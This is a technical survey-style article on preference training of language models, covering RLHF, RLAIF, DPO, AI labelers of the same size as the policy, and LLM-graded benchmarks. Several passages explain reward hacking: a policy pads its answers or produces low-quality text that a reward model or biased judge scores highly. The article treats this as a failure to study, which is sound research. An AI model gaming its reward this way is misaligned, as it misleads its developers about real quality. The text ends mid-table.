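# Same-size AI labelers and self-rewarding loops in preference training

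## Preference training and where the labels come from

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. At first, people supplied these judgments. Since 2022, researchers have also taken them from other language models, often using a large model to supervise a smaller one. In some experiments, the judge is no larger than the model being trained, or is the same model. When such training still improves the answers, the improvement cannot be due to a larger judge, and where it comes from and how long it can continue are open questions.

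The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The person or model that compares or scores its answers is called the labeler, or judge.

### Learning from comparisons

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good example answers and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Researchers usually measure the gains from preference training against the resulting SFT model, also called the supervised baseline.

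SFT gives the model answers to imitate but none to avoid. Comparisons provide both, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In a well-known example of training on both demonstrations and comparisons, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The fine-tuning set had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6%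 of the time, which is a useful baseline for judging an AI labeler's agreement with humans.

To turn pairs into a training signal, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability that one answer beats another depend on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

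The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

A reward model is a network that estimates this score. Developers commonly take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimize

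$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_i^{+}$ is its chosen answer, $y_i^{-}$ is its rejected answer, and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger reward models could be unstable in training.

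The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy toward answers with high scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

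The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers close to those of the SFT model, and its scores become unreliable for answers unlike them. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd or low-quality text that earns a high score, a failure known as reward hacking.

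### Direct preference optimization

PPO training uses a lot of memory because it holds four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey they have since extended to include work from 2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

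Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalized objective above, which has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is expensive, since it sums over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

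where $\pi_r$ is that best policy. The last term is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains contains no separate reward, and the policy can learn from the pairs directly by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

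As before, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are its chosen and rejected answers, $N$ is the number of pairs, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to that model, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The new quantity $h_\theta$ compares the policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's, on a logarithmic scale. The two models are normally identical at the start of training, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss for each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term inside the sigmoid becomes about 0.14 and the loss for that pair drops to about 0.626.

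In DPO, the size of each update depends on how badly the policy's implied rewards misorder the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss has a term for where a label came from or how good it is. When a machine labeler gets a pair wrong that the policy already orders correctly, DPO gives that pair extra weight.

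For mathematics and code, a program can now replace preference labels by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Wang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, learned to produce long chains of reasoning from rewards based on such checks. Preference labels matter most where no check like this exists, such as for the quality of a summary or the helpfulness of advice.

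### AI models as labelers

Anthropic made the first prominent attempt to replace human labelers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, had it criticize and revise its own answers to provocative prompts, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, typically a pretrained language model without further tuning, received the conversation, both answers as options A and B, and one of 16 principles drawn at random, such as a request to pick the less harmful answer.

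The label was the probability that the feedback model gave to each option. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. When a feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1, and Bai and colleagues got better results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. They combined 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still judged helpfulness, and they wrote the principles and worked examples in the prompts.

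Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. Part of that difference may come from a change in instructions. The older human labels had probably rewarded evasive refusals, whereas the crowdworkers in the final comparison were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. With too much training, some models became overly harsh or ended their answers with stock reassurances.

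Google researchers then replaced all the human labels with AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with the same procedure using human feedback (RLHF). The labeler was the largest version of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, and the policy was the smallest. On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

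### Four relations between labeler and policy

A large labeler can help train a smaller model because it is better at telling good summaries from bad ones, and its labels pass on some of that ability. Researchers call this distillation. It is useful, but it does not show that a model can improve without a better model to learn from. How strongly a reported gain supports that possibility depends on how the labeler and the policy are related.

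- **A larger model.** The gain may be a transfer of ability from the stronger model, and the experiment cannot separate this from any other cause.
- **A separate model of the same size.** A labeler with about as many parameters as the policy has no advantage of scale to pass on. Its training may still differ. In Lee and colleagues' same-size experiment the labeler had gone through general instruction tuning, while the policy came from fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, so the labels could carry something that the policy's own training had left out.
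- **The same frozen checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. If the labeler is the checkpoint from which the policy starts, it has neither greater size nor different training to contribute. Lee and colleagues reserve the term strict self-improvement for this case. The remaining outside inputs are the prompts and the written grading instructions. The gain must otherwise come from something the model could already do, for instance recognizing the better of two answers more reliably than it writes one.
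- **The policy's own current version.** In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) the policy judges its own answers, trains on the verdicts and then judges again in its new state. The first such round has no stronger teacher either. In later rounds the judge changes along with the writer, so a gain may reflect better judging, and a mistaken preference can feed back into the next set of labels.

Only a larger labeler brings a bigger model's ability into the training. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of ability, since a newer model may outperform an older one of the same size. The frozen checkpoint is therefore a cleaner test than a separate model.

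### How researchers measure the gains

When a policy is trained on its own ratings, a rise in those ratings is weak evidence that the policy has improved. Researchers therefore use outside measures, two of which rely on human judgment.

Labeler agreement is the share of preference pairs on which the AI labeler picks the same answer as a human. Random guessing would score 50%. On Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues measured 78.0% agreement for the large PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. They compared these figures with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement among humans. That comparison probably favors the AI labelers, because the test pairs for summaries included only those on which the human annotator had expressed high confidence.

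The human win rate is the share of cases in which people prefer one policy's answer to another's, so 50% means the two are tied. It measures the finished policy rather than the labels. People tend to favor longer answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer. In summarization, the policy trained on AI labels had a 71% win rate, which fell to 59% after a statistical correction for length.

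Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, many studies of self-judged training rely on three benchmarks graded by a language model.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scores every reply out of 10, and a model's final score is the average of these scores.

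AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote, and the average probability of preferring the tested model is its win rate. Longer answers can easily inflate this raw figure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for detailed ones. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the grader's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction covers only length, so a grader's bias toward lists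 or a certain tone still affects the score.

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) selected them from 200,000 prompts on the site. The grader first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with a GPT-4 answer on a five-point scale. It makes the comparison twice, once with each answer first.

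Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on 20 leading models of April 2024. Separability in the table is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Score out of 10 | Win rate | Win rate |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |

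These figures come from the paper that introduced Arena-Hard. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 for their own benchmark, using a different set of models. MT-Bench's low separability matters most here because successive rounds of self-judged training produce models of similar quality, so a small rise in the MT-Bench score between rounds may be noise.

The graders are also imperfect. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell to about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality. When GPT-4 judged two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It also gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, though there was too little data to establish that it favored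 itself. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a later test of such judges, GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt scored from about 51% to 75%.

Language models now commonly grade answers and supply preference labels, and *FairJudge* (2026) treats this dual use as established practice. If a labeler and a benchmark's grader share a bias, training on the labels can raise the benchmark score without improving the answers for human readers.

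## Training a policy on labels from a model of its own size

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested same-size labeling on summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), the smallest PaLM 2 model in their experiments, supplied the labels. The reward model was also an XS model, as was the policy, which had already learned from example summaries. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the supervised baseline 68% of the time, although the labeler's choice matched a human's on only 62.7% of pairs. Whether a model can learn from such weak labels depends on how researchers turn them into a training signal and on what kind of errors they contain.

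### From two summaries to a training signal

The labeler's prompt starts with a preamble that describes the task. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt ends with the Reddit post, the two candidate summaries and the string "Preferred Summary=", which the model should continue with "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues compared a short preamble, essentially just the question of which summary is better, with a detailed one that defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

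The labeler can also reason before it chooses. In that case, the prompt first ends with a request to explain which summary is better, and the model writes an explanation of up to 512 tokens. The researchers add this explanation to the prompt, put the closing string back, and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. They rescale the two probabilities to sum to one.

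The order of the summaries can change which one the labeler prefers, so the researchers query it with the summaries in both orders and average the results. This step matters most for small models. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L, the largest version. When XS did this, it chose the second position 99% of the time.

The following invented numbers show the calculation for summaries A and B. The remaining probability in each query goes to other tokens.

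| Query | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Preference for A | Preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.30 | 0.60 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| B shown first | 0.12 | 0.78 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Average | | | 60% | 40% |

This labeler picks the second position both times, so a single query would return whichever summary came second. The average favors A because A's margin in the second position was wider than B's. If the bias toward the second position is equally strong in both queries, averaging cannot reverse the labeler's preference, but it moves the label toward 50%, so a labeler with a strong position bias produces many weak labels.

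The reward model learns from the 60/40 split itself as a soft label. For one pair, it minimizes

$$\ell = -\big[q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $q$ is the label's preference for A, $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With $q = 0.6$, the loss is lowest, at 0.673, when A leads by about 0.41 points, because the sigmoid of 0.41 is 0.6. If A's lead grows to 2 points, the loss rises to 0.927 and training pulls the scores back together. A hard label of 1 would instead reward an ever larger lead.

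Finally, the policy trains against the reward model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO. The policy writes a summary and the reward model scores it. A value model has meanwhile predicted the score at each step, and the loss compares the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PG}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R - V(s_t)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token that the policy $\pi_\theta$ chose at step $t$, $s_t$ is the post together with the summary so far, $R$ is the reward model's score for the finished summary, and $V(s_t)$ is the predicted score. If the summary scores 1.2 and the prediction was 0.9, the difference is 0.3, and training makes the chosen tokens more likely. A negative difference makes them less likely. The usual KL penalty also applies.

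No human labeled the training pairs, but the process still relied on human judgments and other models. Lee and colleagues chose their prompt by measuring agreement with human preferences on a few thousand pairs. For PaLM 2 L, the detailed preamble with reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed preamble without reasoning lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. PaLM 2 XS used the prompt that had worked best for L. The candidate summaries came from an existing OpenAI dataset, often from different policies. To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers used win rates from an unnamed off-the-shelf language model and read about a dozen examples themselves.

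### The same-size results

With PaLM 2 L as the labeler and everything else unchanged, the win rate over the supervised baseline was 71%, three percentage points higher than with XS. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two labelers led to equally good policies. The evidence for a difference is weak, but the result does not show that the labelers are equivalent.

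Length accounts for part of both gains. After Lee and colleagues corrected for it, the win rate was 59% with either labeler. This cuts the same-size gain over an even split from 18 points to 9 and removes the larger labeler's advantage. The correction is approximate because it assumes that a simple logistic regression captures how length affects people's choices.

The labeler and the starting policy were different checkpoints, so Lee and colleagues do not call this experiment strict self-improvement. The labeler had been tuned to follow written instructions and could apply the preamble's definition of a good summary, while the policy had learned to imitate what Reddit users wrote.

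A second test with the same model family makes the labeler's size look more important. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used online DPO to train an XS policy to summarize Reddit posts. At each step, the current policy writes two answers, the labeler picks one, and the policy trains on that pair. Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged the results against those of the supervised baseline, an offline DPO policy (trained on pairs collected in advance), and an RLHF policy.

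| Labeler for the XS policy | Win rate over supervised baseline | Win rate over offline DPO | Win rate over RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

The gap between the labelers is 13 points against the supervised baseline and 37 points against the RLHF policy. Almost any preference training beats the baseline, so a better labeler can add little to the win rate. This may also partly explain the small gap between 68% and 71% in the earlier experiment, since both figures are win rates against a baseline. Gemini Pro's verdicts may be biased, because online DPO made answers longer and language model graders often favor length. Human raters gave the policy trained on XS labels 3.41 out of 5, close to the 3.38 for RLHF and the 3.46 for offline DPO.

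Guo and colleagues also tried a labeler smaller than the policy. On a helpfulness task, a PaLM 2 S policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS beat its supervised baseline 77.4% of the time, compared with 92.2% with labels from PaLM 2 L. They argue that choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one, so a weaker model can still give useful feedback.

### How weak labels can still help

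Random labeling errors matter less as the number of labels grows. Suppose every label has the same probability $p$ of matching the human preference, and errors on different pairs are independent. Count a correct label as $+1$ and a wrong one as $-1$. The average label is then

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A perfect labeler scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. XS, with $p = 0.627$, scores 0.254, and L, with $p = 0.780$, scores 0.56, so on average a label from XS pushes training in the right direction a little less than half as strongly as a label from L.

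Over $n$ labels, the useful signal grows in proportion to $n$, while random noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(2p-1)}{s}$$

where $s$ is the amount of noise per label. If $s$ is the same for both labelers, XS needs $(0.56/0.254)^2 \approx 4.9$ times as many labels to match L. This assumption is reasonable when most of the noise comes from differences between the pairs themselves. If labeling errors were the only source of noise, L's labels would also be less noisy and the factor would be about 6.6.

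The OpenAI dataset contains about 92,000 comparisons. By the factor of 4.9, 92,000 labels from XS are equivalent to about 19,000 from L. If a reward model learns most of what it can from 19,000 good labels, the two labelers would lead to similar policies.

The reward models' accuracy on held-out human preferences is consistent with some averaging of this kind. The reward model trained on XS labels was right 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than XS itself, and the one trained on L's labels was right 74.2% of the time, slightly less often than L. The labelers were 15 points apart in accuracy, while the reward models were 8 points apart. This comparison is rough because the labelers and reward models were tested on different pairs.

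Position bias may also make the XS labels more useful than their 62.7% agreement suggests. If the averaged label was no better than a coin flip on the 56% of pairs where XS chose the same position both times, XS must have been right on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives about 84% for L. Under this assumption, XS made most of its errors on pairs where its two answers contradicted each other. Averaging tends to bring those labels close to 50%, so they have little influence on the reward model.

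Real errors, however, are more common on some pairs than on others. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, used Llama-3.3-70B to label pairs from the same OpenAI dataset and found it less accurate on pairs where human annotators had been less confident. Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on high-confidence pairs, so both XS and L probably did worse on the full training set.

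Agreement with humans also doesn't reliably predict how good the final policy will be. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels that L produced with different prompts. One set of labels agreed with humans 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. People preferred the policy trained on the second set 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Yet the preferred policy's reward model was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Two policies are too few to establish how label quality affects the outcome, and the researchers call for more experiments.

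### Errors that do not average out

The calculation above fails when a labeler repeats the same kind of mistake. Two labelers could each agree with humans on 62.7% of pairs, one making errors at random and the other always picking the longer summary. A reward model can recover the human ranking from enough of the first labeler's labels. If it is trained on the second labeler's labels instead, it learns to score length, and more labels only reinforce this. A policy trained on those scores learns to pad its summaries.

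*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models an AI labeler's estimate of an answer's quality as $R_{\mathrm{AI}}(x) = R^*(x) + \delta(x)$, where $R^*$ is the true quality and $\delta$ is a fixed bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Random errors shrink as the dataset grows, but $\delta$ stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. More labels give a more precise estimate of the AI's preference, which may still differ from the human one.

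Swapping the order of the summaries stops a preference for the second position from consistently favoring either one. It doesn't correct a preference for length or a confident tone, because those features stay with the answer in either position. A same-size labeler that shares pretraining with the policy may also rate false claims the policy generates as plausible. In summarization, the labeler can check a claim against the post, but an open question comes with no such reference.

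Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *HRLAIF* that systematic labeling errors affected the trained policy. Their labeler was ChatGPT, so this was not a same-size test, but they used a similar procedure with reasoning and swapped answers. The labels matched human checks on 78% of open questions, 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. On math and multiple-choice questions, the labeler tended to reward detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct. After training, human evaluators preferred the policy's answers more often in comparisons, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

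The researchers then gave the labeler the standard answers to the math and multiple-choice questions so that it could check correctness first. Label accuracy rose to 80% and 82%, and satisfaction ended 2.08 points above its level before reinforcement learning. They also added training on harmful prompts, so better labels may not explain the whole recovery.

### The quality of the supervised data

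Preference training can also look effective because the supervised baseline learned from poor examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. Some of the gain from the labels might therefore make up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers.

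To test this, they fine-tuned several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on instructions from a public dataset. In the standard setup, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. This often improved the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. However, fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, preference training added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results.

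The setup should have favored preference training, since the model that supplied the preferences also graded the final answers with the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to explain why preference training still did not come out ahead. In their simulation, there are 100 possible answers, and a strong teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile of quality while a weak student's center on the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improves the student, but few of those answers are good enough to lift it to the teacher's level, which it can reach directly by copying the teacher.

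A same-size labeler rules out one version of this criticism, because there is no larger model whose ability the labels could pass on. But Sharma and colleagues identified a mismatch between the labeler and whoever wrote the supervised examples, which can exist at any size. In the XS experiment, Reddit users wrote the examples by summarizing their own posts. These summaries were easy to improve on, since people preferred those of the policy trained on L's labels 79% of the time. The instruction-tuned XS model's labels may well have reflected a higher standard for summaries than the examples did.

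A useful control would be to fine-tune the policy on summaries written by the instruction-tuned XS model itself. If that policy also beat the baseline about 68% of the time, the preference labels would have added nothing beyond what imitation provides. If it won less often, the comparisons would have contributed something that training on the model's summaries does not. Lee and colleagues partly avoid the problem in a separate experiment on helpful dialogue, where the same checkpoint is both the starting policy and the labeler, and scores the answers directly.

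The simulation by Sharma and colleagues also suggests that their conclusion may be weaker when the labeler is no larger than the policy. Imitation does better in the simulation because the teacher writes much better answers than the student. If the labeler writes no better than the policy, copying it would help little, but picking out the policy's better answers could still help. This requires the policy to produce some good answers and the labeler to recognize them, which XS could do only weakly.

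### Evidence from other and newer models

The same-size results above all come from PaLM 2, a 2023 model family. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) offers a small check with models that answer questions about images. With LLaVA 1.6-7B as the judge, online DPO improved the overall performance of a base model of the same size. A 34-billion-parameter judge gave more consistent gains across benchmarks, which matches the pattern in PaLM 2.

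No one seems to have published a repeat of the XS experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Lin and colleagues came closest, rerunning the labeling procedure on newer policies as a baseline for their own method. But their labeler, Llama-3.3-70B, was larger than the policies it labeled pairs for, which had 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On summarization, GPT-4o picked the trained policies' outputs over those of their starting models 80%, 85% and 90% of the time.

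The 32-billion-parameter policy improved the most, although its labeler was only about twice its size, while the 2-billion-parameter policy's labeler was 35 times its size. This suggests that the gains did not come mainly from transferring ability from a larger labeler. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labeler's size, because the three policies came from different model families and a bigger policy may learn more from the same feedback. After training, all three policies scored about 1.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

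## Scoring outputs directly instead of training a reward model

In the same-size experiment on summaries, the policy trained against a reward model that had learned from the labeler's comparisons, an arrangement known as distilled AI feedback. Lee and colleagues also tried direct AI feedback, in which the labeler itself scores each new answer during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeler, people preferred the direct method's results. In one of these experiments, the labeler and the starting policy were the same checkpoint.

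### From a rating to a reward

The labeler's prompt contains a short instruction, the Reddit post and a single summary. It asks for a score from 1 for an awful summary to 10 for a perfect one and ends with "SCORE:". The labeler writes no reasoning. Lee and colleagues read the probability that it assigns to each of the ten scores, rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one, and compute the average score

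$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary and $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the rescaled probability of score $i$. They then convert the result to a reward between −1 and 1. If this conversion is linear, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{s(y\mid x) - 5.5}{4.5}$$

so that an average of 1 gives −1 and an average of 10 gives 1. The following invented probabilities show the calculation for two summaries of one post. All other scores have a probability of zero.

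| | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Average score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.95 | 0.32 |
| Summary B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.30 | 0.18 |

The most likely score is 7 for both summaries, so using only that score would give them the same reward. The average separates them, which helps when a labeler gives most reasonable answers the same score. If the value model had predicted a reward of 0.25, training would make the tokens of summary A more likely and those of summary B less likely.

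### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers. As the policy trains, its answers become less like those in the set and the reward model's scores become less reliable, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. Suppose the training pairs contain summaries of 20 to 50 words, and the longer one is usually better because it covers more of the post being summarized. The reward model may learn to score longer summaries higher. Once the policy starts writing 80-word summaries, the score may keep rising even if the extra words are padding.

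Developers can retrain the reward model on new labels for the policy's latest answers, but this takes time. In the summarization experiment, the labeled summaries often came from other policies, so the reward model's training data differed from the policy's outputs even before reinforcement learning began. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* distinguishes this initial shift from the gradual one that follows as the policy changes.

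A direct labeler has not been trained on a narrow set of summaries, so it does not become outdated as the policy's summaries move away from that set. However, it is also frozen, and it may misjudge the unusual answers a policy produces after long training.

### Results with PaLM 2 XS as the labeler

Human evaluators gave the direct method the advantage on summaries, and the advantage survived a correction for length.

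| Comparison | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: direct over supervised baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Summaries: distilled over supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: direct over distilled | 60% | 56% |
| Helpful dialogue: direct over supervised baseline | 66% | Not reported |

The difference between 74% and 68% is statistically significant, and so is the 60% result in the side-by-side comparison. The corrected figures are also consistent with one another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one policy beats the baseline 65% of the time and another beats it 59% of the time, the first should beat the second about 56% of the time.

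Direct scoring by XS also did slightly better against the baseline than the 71% reached with distilled labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Lee and colleagues don't report a side-by-side comparison of those two policies, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two XS versions.

For helpful dialogue, the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS was both the starting policy and the labeler, which stayed frozen while the policy trained. Lee and colleagues call this a strict example of self-improvement. Neither copy had already been trained with reinforcement learning (RL), so the labeler could not pass on the results of earlier RL-based preference training. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes a related method called RLC, which also uses a model's evaluations of its own answers as rewards.

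The same-checkpoint design also deals with the possibility that a policy could gain just as much by imitating its labeler. Here the labeler's answers are the starting policy's own answers, and fine-tuning a model on an unselected sample of these has no effect on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

The expression inside the brackets is the direction in which training on answer $y$ moves the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$. These directions average to zero over answers the policy generates, so the scores must have favored better answers often enough to move the policy in a useful direction.

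Sharma and colleagues identified a mismatch between a strong labeler and weaker supervised examples. That mismatch cannot easily explain the dialogue result, because the labeler was no stronger than the model whose answers it scored. Still, this is a single result from a 2023 model, and some of the gain could reflect longer answers, although correcting for length on the same task lowered the win rate for distilled feedback from PaLM 2 L only from 63% to 61%.

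Lee and colleagues also used outside judgment after training, to choose the final policy from four checkpoints with high rewards. This could have raised the win rate somewhat, and it made them less likely to select a policy that had learned to exploit the labeler's mistakes.

### What could explain the difference

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scoring did better: it avoids staleness, and it uses the labeler's judgment without distilling it into another model. Their experiment cannot separate these reasons, and the two methods also differ in other ways. The direct labeler scored each summary without writing any reasoning, while the labeler for the distilled version received a more detailed prompt, wrote out its reasoning and chose between two summaries. The direct reward also has a fixed range, unlike a reward model's score, so the same KL penalty may restrain the two policies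 to different degrees.

The XS reward model matched human preferences slightly more often than the XS labeler did, so distillation did not obviously make the labels less accurate. But this comparison is rough, and because it used existing summaries, it doesn't show how accurate the reward model was on the policy's later answers.

The format of the labels may matter more than it first appears. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats by having a range of language models judge the same pairs of answers in each. In one, the model scored each answer separately, and the higher score counted as its preference. In the other, it chose between the two answers. The table shows agreement with human preferences for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

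| Judge | Summaries, scores | Summaries, choices | Helpfulness, scores | Helpfulness, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.3% | 65.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% |
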